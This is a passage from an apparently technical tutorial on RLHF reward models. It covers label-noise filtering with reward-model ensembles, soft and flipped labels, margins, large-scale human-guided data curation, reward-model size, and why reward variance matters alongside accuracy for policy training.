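About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. This can happen because the models saw each pair only once, and a single pair changes the scores much less than thousands of other pairs with similar responses do. A negative mean therefore shows that a label conflicts with the rest of the dataset, which often indicates a mistake but doesn't prove one.

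Three pairs from the paper show how widely the mean gap across the ten reward models varies. When a user asked for a singer's home address, the labeller chose a refusal over a response that supplied one, and the mean gap was 9.16 with a standard deviation of 0.99. In another pair, both responses to a request for a running routine were short questions about what the user wanted, and the mean was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.22. A pair about how to study for a test had a mean of −5.86 and a standard deviation of 0.75. Across the dataset, the standard deviation was largest at the two extremes. But the means of the first and third pairs are still eight or nine standard deviations from zero, so one reward model would almost certainly have sorted them the same way as ten, and the extra models matter mainly for pairs with means near zero.

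To check the sorting, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge groups of 500 validation pairs. It agreed with the human label on 16.4% of the pairs in the group with the lowest means, 54.4% in the group with means near zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest means. The lowest group is only the bottom 3% of about 17,000 validation pairs, so its result doesn't imply that 84% of all labels with a negative mean are wrong.

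They also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data, ordered by mean gap. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The remaining six tenths were all useful for training, although the highest tenth did not produce the best model.

Part of that result follows from the sorting. Even if labellers disagreed only as much as Bradley–Terry predicts, 27% of labels would favour the lower-scoring response at a true gap of 1, and a model trained only on that 27% would learn the opposite of the usual preference. Accuracy can therefore fall below chance without any labelling mistakes, and the quarter of pairs with a negative mean is not an error rate. GPT-4's judgements are better evidence because they weren't used to sort the pairs. They show that the responses in the lowest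 group usually differ in a way that another judge can see, but not whether the labeller made a mistake or had different preferences.

### Flipped and soft labels

One loss covers the main ways of treating a suspect label. If $\Delta$ is the reward model's current score gap, it is

$$L_\alpha = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the ordinary loss. With $\alpha = 1$, only the second term remains, which is the ordinary loss with the two responses swapped (label flipping). Values in between give soft labels, also known as label smoothing.

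The gradient with respect to the score gap $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\alpha)$, which reaches zero when $\Delta = \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. With an ordinary label ($\alpha = 0$), the loss always pushes the gap wider. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it stops doing so at a gap of 2.2, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it pulls the two scores together.

If a label is right with probability $q$, the value that fits is $\alpha = 1-q$. GPT-4's agreement rates give a rough idea of what this would mean for each group, if one takes GPT-4's judgements as the truth:

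| Validation pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the label | Matching $\alpha$ | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean gap | 16.4% | 0.84 | −1.6 |
| Mean gap near zero | 54.4% | 0.46 | 0.2 |
| Highest mean gap | 95.6% | 0.04 | 3.1 |

Flipping the labels in the lowest group would make 84% of them right, so mostly wrong labels can be more useful than uncertain ones. A label that is right 54% of the time is little better than a coin toss, though a soft label can still teach the model that the gap between the two responses is small.

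The table also shows why assuming a single error rate for the whole dataset works badly. Many standard methods for noisy labels make this assumption, and Wang and colleagues found them poorly suited to preferences. Their own treatments depend on the pair. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths clearly improved the reward models trained on those tenths, and soft labels also worked on the lowest tenth. Soft labels made almost no difference on a tenth with means near zero.

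Soft labels also helped with the tenth of pairs that had the strongest preferences. With hard labels, the training loss on these pairs fell quickly to zero while the validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues think the model had found surface patterns that were enough to separate these easy pairs. Soft labels kept the training loss from reaching zero and improved validation accuracy.

Removing or flipping minority labels increases the learned reward gap between responses without changing their ranking, so accuracy doesn't reveal the effect. Suppose labellers chose the better response in 73 of 100 comparisons with a true gap of 1. Ordinary training learns a gap of $\ln(73/27) = 1.0$. If a filter drops 20 of the 27 minority labels, the gap becomes $\ln(73/7) = 2.3$, and if it flips them, $\ln(93/7) = 2.6$. Either change removes evidence of how close the two responses were. The gap is now more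 than twice as large relative to the KL penalty, so a value of $\beta$ that suited the original reward model may be too small for the new one.

### Margins with and without ratings

Margins also change how far apart the reward model scores two responses. *Llama 2* uses the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses and $m$ is a margin that is larger for clearer preferences. The gradient with respect to $\Delta$ has size $1-\sigma(\Delta-m)$. At a gap of 3, this is 0.05 without a margin and 0.5 with $m = 3$, so training keeps widening the gap for clear preferences. A margin also makes a wrong label more damaging, because at a gap of 0, $m = 3$ raises the gradient from 0.5 to 0.95.

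Most datasets don't record how clear each preference was, so Wang and colleagues used the mean gap from their ten models as the margin. The formula in their paper places the margin outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training, so it is probably a misprint for the Llama 2 form. Margins improved the reward model when applied to all pairs. On the strongest tenth, they added little by themselves because those gaps were already large, but margins and soft labels together worked particularly well. This may be because the combination gives each pair a target gap that reflects the strength of its preference. If $\Delta - m$ replaces $\Delta$ in both terms of the soft-label loss, the target becomes $m + \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, and training stops widening the gap once it reaches that value.

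Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose a way to get margins without numerical ratings. Annotators would see two labelled pairs, which can come from different prompts, and pick the one with the stronger preference. If $\Delta_s$ is the gap in the stronger pair and $\Delta_w$ the gap in the weaker one, the reward-model loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta_s - \text{sg}[\Delta_w]\big)$$

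The weaker gap serves as the margin for the stronger one. "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which makes the training software treat $\Delta_w$ as a fixed number. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. If the stronger gap is 1.5 and the weaker gap is 0.8, the gradient on the stronger pair is 0.33, compared with 0.18 without a margin.

Chittepu and colleagues ran their main experiments with DPO, on policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The DPO version of their method was unstable at first, so they limited the margin to a fixed range and computed it with a slowly updated copy of the policy. Training took 1.24 times as long as ordinary DPO for the same number of steps. They derived most of their strength labels from scores that language models had given the responses in UltraFeedback.

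When preferences were matched so that each took the stronger role equally often, the policy's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses was about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline. Matching them at random gave lower accuracy but better generated text. Under random matching, a preference that is stronger than 90% of the others supplies the gradient in about 90% of its comparisons, and one that is stronger than only 10% does so in about 10%, so the weaker a preference is, the less weight it gets. When a language model supplied the strength labels directly, random matching still improved the generated text, but not accuracy. The experiments do not establish whether people can reliably compare the strength of two preferences.

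### The effect on PPO

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to a better policy. Wang and colleagues ran PPO with five reward models: an ordinary one, one with margins alone, one with flipped labels, one with flipped labels and margins, and one with margins plus soft labels on the pairs with a negative mean. They left out the KL penalty to make differences between the reward models easier to see.

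The policy's KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply late in training and fluctuated widely with the ordinary and margin-only reward models, but rose steadily with the three reward models trained with suspect labels corrected. Correcting the labels therefore seems to have stabilized training, while margins alone did not. Most teams do use a KL penalty, which would restrain all five policies, so the difference may be smaller in their runs.

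GPT-4 then compared the final responses on 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones. Policies trained with the new reward models did clearly better on the harmful prompts and made smaller gains on the ordinary ones. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. In one example, a homeless user wrote about wanting to live in a Walmart. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model said it couldn't provide any information, while the policy whose reward model used soft labels and margins advised against it and suggested organizations that could help with shelter.

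### Adding human judgement: Skywork-Reward-V2

Voting can use only the information already in the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, added new human judgements and used them to guide automatic filtering on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Over 99% of the pairs contained text from language models. The process had two stages:

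1. Language models describe each pair in the first-stage pool. The description covers the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good response needs, and how to judge this particular pair.
2. Human annotators check a small share of the pairs against these descriptions. They have to use a search engine to check facts and may consult language models, but they make the final decision. The results are the "gold" labels.
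3. The team trains a reward model on "silver" labels, which come from language models, and tests it on the gold pairs.
4. For each gold pair, the team looks for similar pairs in the pool. It retrieves eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong. If the model gave the right answer probability $p$, it retrieves $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four for $p = 0.6$ and one for $p = 0.95$.
5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and a vote combines their answers. The team repeats this cycle eight times, until it has about a million pairs.
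6. In the second stage, with no further human labelling, two reward models check the remaining tens of millions of pairs. One is the best model from the first stage and the other has trained only on gold labels. Where the first-stage model disagrees with a pair's label, language models judge the pair again. A pair keeps its label if the gold model agrees with it and either the first-stage model or the language models do too.

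Fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of this process on an early version with 16 million pairs. The table gives average scores on reward-model benchmarks as they added data:

| Training data | Start | After 4 cycles | After 8 cycles |
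|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with flipped labels | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The first row shows that adding more pairs did little without filtering. Training on another 12 million unfiltered pairs in the second stage produced a model no better than the one trained on the small starting set. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. More data did help once it was filtered, and the largest gains came when the second stage added most of the filtered pairs. In the final version, flipping labels among the 14 million discarded pairs and adding them back raised the average score from 85.8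 to 88.6.

Careful human labels improved the reward model more than quick ones. Its score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had the descriptions from step 1, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. A second round of quick labelling would therefore probably be a poor use of money.

Relabelling with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, possibly because their judgements were too coarse. For example, in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a language model with 72 billion parameters gave two Spanish translations overall scores of 100 out of 100, although one was correct and the other was a jumble of fragments in several languages. When the model had to answer specific questions, such as whether the translation was accurate and complete,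 the scores were 95 and 0. Gold examples in the prompt also made the judgements more useful, adding 0.9 points in Liu and colleagues' test.

The new reward model also produced a better policy. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose supervised version averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Training with an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size lowered the average to 31.6, while training with the new one raised it to 40.9.

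### How much to discard

Wang and colleagues' results suggest removing or correcting the lowest fifth of the pairs, and Liu and colleagues discarded about a third of theirs before flipping labels. The right amount depends on the data and the filter, so neither figure is a general rule.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tested how many closely scored pairs to discard before training with DPO. The researchers sampled two responses to each of 130,000 prompts, scored them against a checklist for that prompt, and discarded the pairs with the closest scores. They measured closeness either by the overall score or by the largest difference on any single checklist item. The choice of measure made almost no difference to the trained policy when they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, and performance fell sharply with either measure when they discarded 90%. The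 paper concludes that some harder pairs are worth keeping. That is plausible, but discarding 90% leaves only about 13,000 pairs, so the smaller dataset may account for part of the drop. The main experiments discarded 60% and still improved the policy on all five benchmarks.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public DPO datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They then built a new dataset from all five, keeping only pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that outscored the rejected one and scored above a threshold. The result had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the originals. Filtering with a single threshold can also change the mix of tasks.

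A Llama policy trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on average than one trained on TuluDPO, at 54.2 against 54.0, but did worse at following precise instructions, writing code and solving problems from the MATH benchmark. The filtered data's share of information-seeking prompts was 20 percentage points lower than TuluDPO's, and its share of reasoning prompts was 13 points lower. Djuhera and colleagues relaxed the rule on prompt quality and added back 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, along with 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with prompts of average quality. The chosen response still had to score higher than the rejected one. The average rose to 56.0, and the policy beat the TuluDPO version in all three weak areas. Applying thresholds within each type of task would avoid much of this problem.

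The DPO results only partly carry over to reward models. DPO uses the same loss as a reward model, so flipped labels, soft labels and margins have the same effect on the gradient. Filtering has a different effect because DPO trains the policy directly on the responses in the pairs. If a filter removes most of the coding pairs, a DPO policy trains on little code during this stage. A PPO policy can still train on coding prompts, but its reward model may have learned too little about code to score the responses well. The general lesson about task balance should still hold for PPO, but teams will have to find their own thresholds.

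### Mistakes and minority opinions

The main objection to all these methods is that they are circular, because a filter built from reward models favours labels that match what those models already predict. It can catch an isolated labelling error, but it will miss any mistake that most labellers share, and it may treat a correct minority judgement as an error.

The hurried labellers described earlier chose the copied summary of the beach post 60% of the time. The other 40% of their labels were correct but would tend to have a negative mean gap. Flipping them would make every label favour the worse summary. Without the filter, the reward model would still have preferred the copy, but by a small margin whose effect a strong KL penalty could have limited.

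Wang and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. On the original human-labelled validation set, the ordinary and margin-only reward models were more accurate than the ones trained on corrected labels. They attribute this to overfitting to noise, but purely random mistakes in the training data can't help a model predict other people's choices on new pairs. The ordinary model must have learned something that recurs across the labels, which could be a shared bias or a real preference that the correction removed. The corrected models did better overall on validation pairs labelled by GPT-4, but GPT-4 may have some of the same biases as the reward models.

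People who check the filter's decisions can provide stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues drew random samples of pairs that their filter had kept or flipped, and measured how often human judgements matched the result:

| Reward models used as the filter | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier Skywork models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
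| Model trained only on gold labels | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The objection clearly applies to the two earlier models, since people disagreed with 40% of the label flips those models made. Combining the two models worked slightly worse than using the better one alone. Training on carefully checked labels reduced the disagreement to 8%, so human judgement from outside the original dataset can largely remove the circularity.

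Relabelling helps less with matters of taste. Liu and colleagues' annotators followed guidelines that language models had written for each pair, prioritised objective and uncontroversial choices, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. The researchers acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. When language models relabelled the gold pairs with human guidance and similar examples, they matched the human labels on 93% of objective pairs but 84% of subjective ones.

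Some evidence suggests that filtering did not move the data away from what ordinary users like. One benchmark uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Liu and colleagues' main model correctly predicted 77.3% of these votes, compared with 62.2% for the earlier Skywork model of the same size and 69.4% for a model trained on 100,000 unfiltered votes from the same website. However, average accuracy can rise while predictions for a minority get worse.

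Checking a filter in this way is cheap compared with labelling the dataset. If the true agreement rate is around 86%, a random sample of about 510 pairs is enough to estimate it to within 3 percentage points. At Liu and colleagues' prices, that costs between about $50 and $360. Measuring the rate separately for each of the 12 task types in their data would take about 6,200 pairs, or two to three weeks of their annotators' time. The sample has to include pairs that the filter removed or flipped, because checking only the surviving pairs would miss good judgements that the filter threw away. Where the checkers disagree with each other, a soft label near one half preserves the disagreement that flipping or deleting the label would hide.

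## How accurate and how large should the reward model be for a given policy?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and scored all of them with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. Ouyang and colleagues report that a 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic. A reward model and a critic of that size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies. Using one reward model throughout also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

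The largest policy was therefore 29 times the size of its reward model. Later experiments tested whether a larger reward model would have helped.

### What a larger reward model adds

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models based on the GLM family, with policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters and reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion. They trained the reward models on preference pairs for chat and on correct-or-incorrect labels for tasks with definite answers, such as maths and code, so the results only partly concern human preferences. The table shows the effect of PPO on the 9-billion-parameter policy. MATH and GSM8K test maths, GPQA tests science, LiveCodeBench tests programming and MMLU tests general knowledge.

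| Reward model | Samples per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

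With four samples per prompt, the larger reward model added 1.2 points to the average. Quadrupling the number of samples added 0.7 points with the small reward model and 0.1 with the large one. Some of these differences are small. GPQA's main set has 448 questions, so 2.5 points is about 11 questions. But the larger reward model did better on all four reasoning benchmarks at both sample counts, which is unlikely to be luck.

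The larger reward model did not help on every benchmark. MMLU scores fell slightly, and the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark for how well answers suit users. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model overfitted the noise in the preference data.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a similar pattern with Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter policy. They trained reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets. They tested each reward model on RewardBench, a public set of labelled pairs, and by best-of-16 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of 16 responses from the supervised model. They then used each reward model for PPO.

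| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | Average of all benchmarks after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

On UltraFeedback, the 70B reward model raised the final average by 0.6 points, mostly through a 5-point gain on GSM8K. With an 8B Llama 3 policy, increasing the reward model from 8B to 70B parameters added 0.9 points. The larger reward model also worked well with a weaker KL penalty and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength, which could reduce tuning somewhat.

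### Why larger policies gain less

Hou and colleagues also kept the reward model at 32 billion parameters and varied the policy's size. The average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one.

A reward model too small for the largest policy may partly explain the smaller gains, but it can't be the whole reason, because gains also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters. A larger policy starts with higher scores and has fewer mistakes left to correct. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards limit how far RLHF scales, and a larger reward model trained on the same labels would learn many of the same errors.

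### What better data adds

Changing the preference data had a much larger effect than changing the reward model's size. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with reward models trained on five datasets, the policy's average score ranged from 55.9 with Chatbot Arena votes to 62.2 with UltraFeedback. That 6.3-point difference is ten times the gain from the larger UltraFeedback reward model. The supervised model scored 56.8, so PPO with the Chatbot Arena votes made it worse, largely because its safety score fell from 91.8 to 79.4.

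In a comparison of 14 datasets using DPO, training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave an average score of 58.0, nearly the same as the 58.1 from Anthropic's 158,530 pairs. Annotators had rated HelpSteer's responses separately on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. UltraFeedback also has separate ratings, and choosing the winner of each pair by their average gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 when using its single overall score.

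A team that needs more data should usually start by adding prompts. Hou and colleagues tested this with 11,000 maths questions and solutions labelled as correct or incorrect. In one series of datasets, they kept all the questions and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from 1,375. The smallest dataset in each series had 55,000 examples. At equal dataset sizes, the reward model trained on more questions consistently picked better answers, and its lead was larger when choosing among 64 answers than among 4. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

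The PPO prompts also have to suit the reward model. Ivison and colleagues raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 62% by training on prompts from its training set with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model did worse on maths prompts than on prompts from UltraFeedback, even though maths was the target. A broader mixture of maths, code and general prompts did not improve overall performance with any of the four reward models.

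### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A reward model with very low accuracy harms the policy. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) ran PPO with four public reward models of about 7 billion parameters. The reward models' accuracy on a cleaned version of Anthropic's test set was 46%, 70%, 72% and 78%. The resulting policies' average reward scores rose in the same order, from −8.5 to −7.5. On the helpfulness prompts alone, however, a reward model with 71% accuracy trained a better policy than one with 80%.

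Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones did. They used PPO to train three T5 models, the largest with about 770 million parameters, to write long answers to factual questions. They varied accuracy by stopping reward-model training at different points. The best policies for relevance, factuality and completeness all came from reward models in the middle of the accuracy range.

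The evaluation makes this hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues scored the policies with other reward models, whose accuracy was 70% for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness. These were only about one percentage point more accurate than the best reward models in the experiment, which reached 69%, 77% and 70%. The study also covered only one dataset and one reward-model architecture. It is weak evidence that accuracy can be too high, but it fits other evidence that accuracy alone is a poor guide.

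In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, the reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark scores were more closely related to results from best-of-N sampling than to results from PPO. Among four reward models that matched the policy's model family and training prompts, benchmark scores ranged from 60.0 to 68.7, while the PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.4. Other reward models scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-N sampling but did worse in PPO, because they came from a different model family than the policy or had trained on different prompts.

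*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how reward models ranked on three benchmarks with how the policies trained on those reward models with PPO ranked. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.03 and 0.14 for two existing benchmarks and 0.37 for the paper's own. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, which is so few that even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

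### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation for the weak link between accuracy and results. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. The reward variance for a prompt $x$ measures those distances among the responses that the policy $\pi$ is likely to write:

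$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled responses.

Suppose the policy writes one of three summaries of the beach post, each with probability 1/3. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling and the nerves, B mentions only the date, and C gets the facts wrong. Their true quality is 1, 0 and −1 respectively, so the average is 0. The table compares three invented reward models after one training step.

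| Reward model | Scores for A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Probability of A after one step | Average true quality after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1, 0, −1 | 100% | 0.67 | 44.8% | 0.22 |
| Narrow | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 100% | 0.0067 | 34.5% | 0.02 |
| Wide, with B and C swapped | 1, −1, 0 | 67% | 0.67 | 44.8% | 0.13 |

The example assumes a policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the number for response $y$ is

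$$\pi(y \mid x)\big(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\big)$$

The gradient for A is 0.33 with the wide scores and 0.033 with the narrow ones. A step with a learning rate of 1 adds that gradient to A's number. The narrow reward model ranks everything correctly but hardly changes the policy. The reward model that confuses B and C improves true quality almost six times as much, because it scores A well above the others.

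The same thing happens in a real language model. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\big)\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

and its length can't exceed the square root of the reward variance multiplied by the typical (root-mean-square) size of $\nabla \log \pi$. If all likely responses get nearly the same score, small changes to the policy barely change its average reward. The objective is then almost flat, and the gradient gives the optimizer little indication of which way to go.

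Because of the KL penalty, a small spread in the scores still matters after long training. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the supervised model's three probabilities are equal, the formula for the best policy gives A a probability of more than 99.99% under the wide scores but 67% under the narrow ones.

### What the theorems establish

Razin and colleagues prove three results. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the time $t_\gamma$ that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by an amount $\gamma$:

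$$t_\gamma \ \ge\ C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of training, and the outer average is over the training prompts. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. If $C$ stays the same, reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time 10 times as long. The bound applies to both the reward model's score and true quality.

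The proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small when the variance is low. Otherwise, the gradient could start small but grow quickly once training began. The theorem gives only a minimum, though, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

The next theorem shows that accuracy can't make up for low variance. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above everything else and ranks nearly all the other pairs wrongly. Razin and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean accurate reward models are bad for training. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow.

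The remaining theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. If a policy almost never writes one of those responses, the reward model that favours it gives nearly all the policy's output the same score. The policy learns very slowly from that reward model, but the same reward model would work well for a policy that often writes the response.

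All three proofs assume exact gradients and extremely small steps. The two proofs, one about accuracy and the other about different policies, also assume that each response has its own adjustable number, as in the example. Real training estimates gradients from samples and uses networks in which a change for one prompt affects others, so the theorems needed an experimental test.

### Testing the theory

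Razin and colleagues started from a supervised 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as true quality, so they could measure it exactly. They relabeled UltraFeedback with ArmoRM and trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, which came from the starting policy, and off-policy pairs, which kept UltraFeedback's responses from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which left the rankings unchanged.

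| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

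Each reward model was used to train a policy for six epochs with RLOO, chosen because it needs much less computing power than PPO. The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first few epochs, even ArmoRM's unaltered scores worked less well than the best of the trained reward models. But true quality levelled off sooner with the trained models and sometimes fell. Accurate models also reached a given level of true quality with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

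The low-variance model is rather artificial. Dividing the scores by 1,000 on half the prompts almost removes those prompts from training, so a slowdown is unsurprising. The result for the unaltered ArmoRM is better evidence that an accurate reward model can still improve a policy slowly.

Multiplying every score by a constant would raise the variance without adding information, so Razin and colleagues put the reward models on the same scale by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. The figures in the table therefore show roughly what share of the total spread lies between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM this is about a quarter, and the rest comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others. Only the differences within a prompt can train the policy to prefer one response over another. In preliminary tests, scaling up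 the rewards did not change the results, possibly because scaling amplifies noise in the gradient along with the signal.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in true quality. But each correlation covers only six reward models, and the correlation with true quality was much weaker in the other three experiments, at 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter policy, 0.39 with a different stand-in for true quality, and 0.26 when the supervised model had trained on the same data as the reward models. The average of variance and accuracy usually predicted true quality better, with correlations of 0.94, 0.89, 0.73 and 0.29 in the same four experiments. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) summarizes the finding as showing that variance matters more than accuracy. The evidence supports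 this well for how fast the training score rises, but less well for true quality.

A second set of experiments used four public reward models and six policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Training with RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance for every policy, always raised the reward model's own score the most but never produced the largest gain in true quality. RM-Gemma-2B was also the least accurate on the policies' own responses. The best reward model varied between policies, as the theory predicts, but the one with the highest RewardBench score came first for four of the six, although its lead on one of those was within the margin of error. RewardBench was more useful here than in Ivison and colleagues' experiment.

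These results may also help explain why larger policies gain less from RLHF. Razin and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger version of three kinds of policy with each of the four reward models. The larger policy had lower reward variance in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and its true quality rose less in 11 of the 12. A stronger policy probably writes fewer obviously bad responses, so its scores vary less. The comparison is rough because the researchers set the reward scale separately for each policy.

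### Does this apply to PPO?

Razin and colleagues ran their experiments with RLOO and used GRPO to repeat some of the ones on public reward models, but they did not test PPO. Their theory concerns the objective, which PPO shares, so low reward variance should also slow PPO down. The size of the slowdown will depend on how the code rescales rewards and advantages.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which would cancel most of the effect of dividing a prompt's scores by 1,000 if the code keeps the KL penalty separate from the reward. PPO code often rescales advantages across the whole batch instead, so the advantages on prompts with reduced scores would remain far smaller than on the others. A policy would therefore probably learn less well from the artificial low-variance reward model with PPO than with GRPO, but this remains a prediction.

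*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows that combining criteria into a single score can reduce reward variance. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored responses from a 4-billion-parameter one against several groups of criteria. The combined score had a variance of 0.10, the lowest of any option, while the groups for instruction following and context awareness each had 0.20. Averaging lowers the variance because a response that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. If four criteria were independent and each had a variance of 0.20, their average would have a variance of 0.05. The policy was frozen during the measurement, so it doesn't show how the lower variance affects learning.

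### Testing a reward model with the policy it will train

A team can measure accuracy and variance on its own policy before paying for a full PPO run. Razin and colleagues' sample sizes are a reasonable starting point:

1. Take 500 of the prompts intended for PPO and sample ten responses to each from the starting policy.
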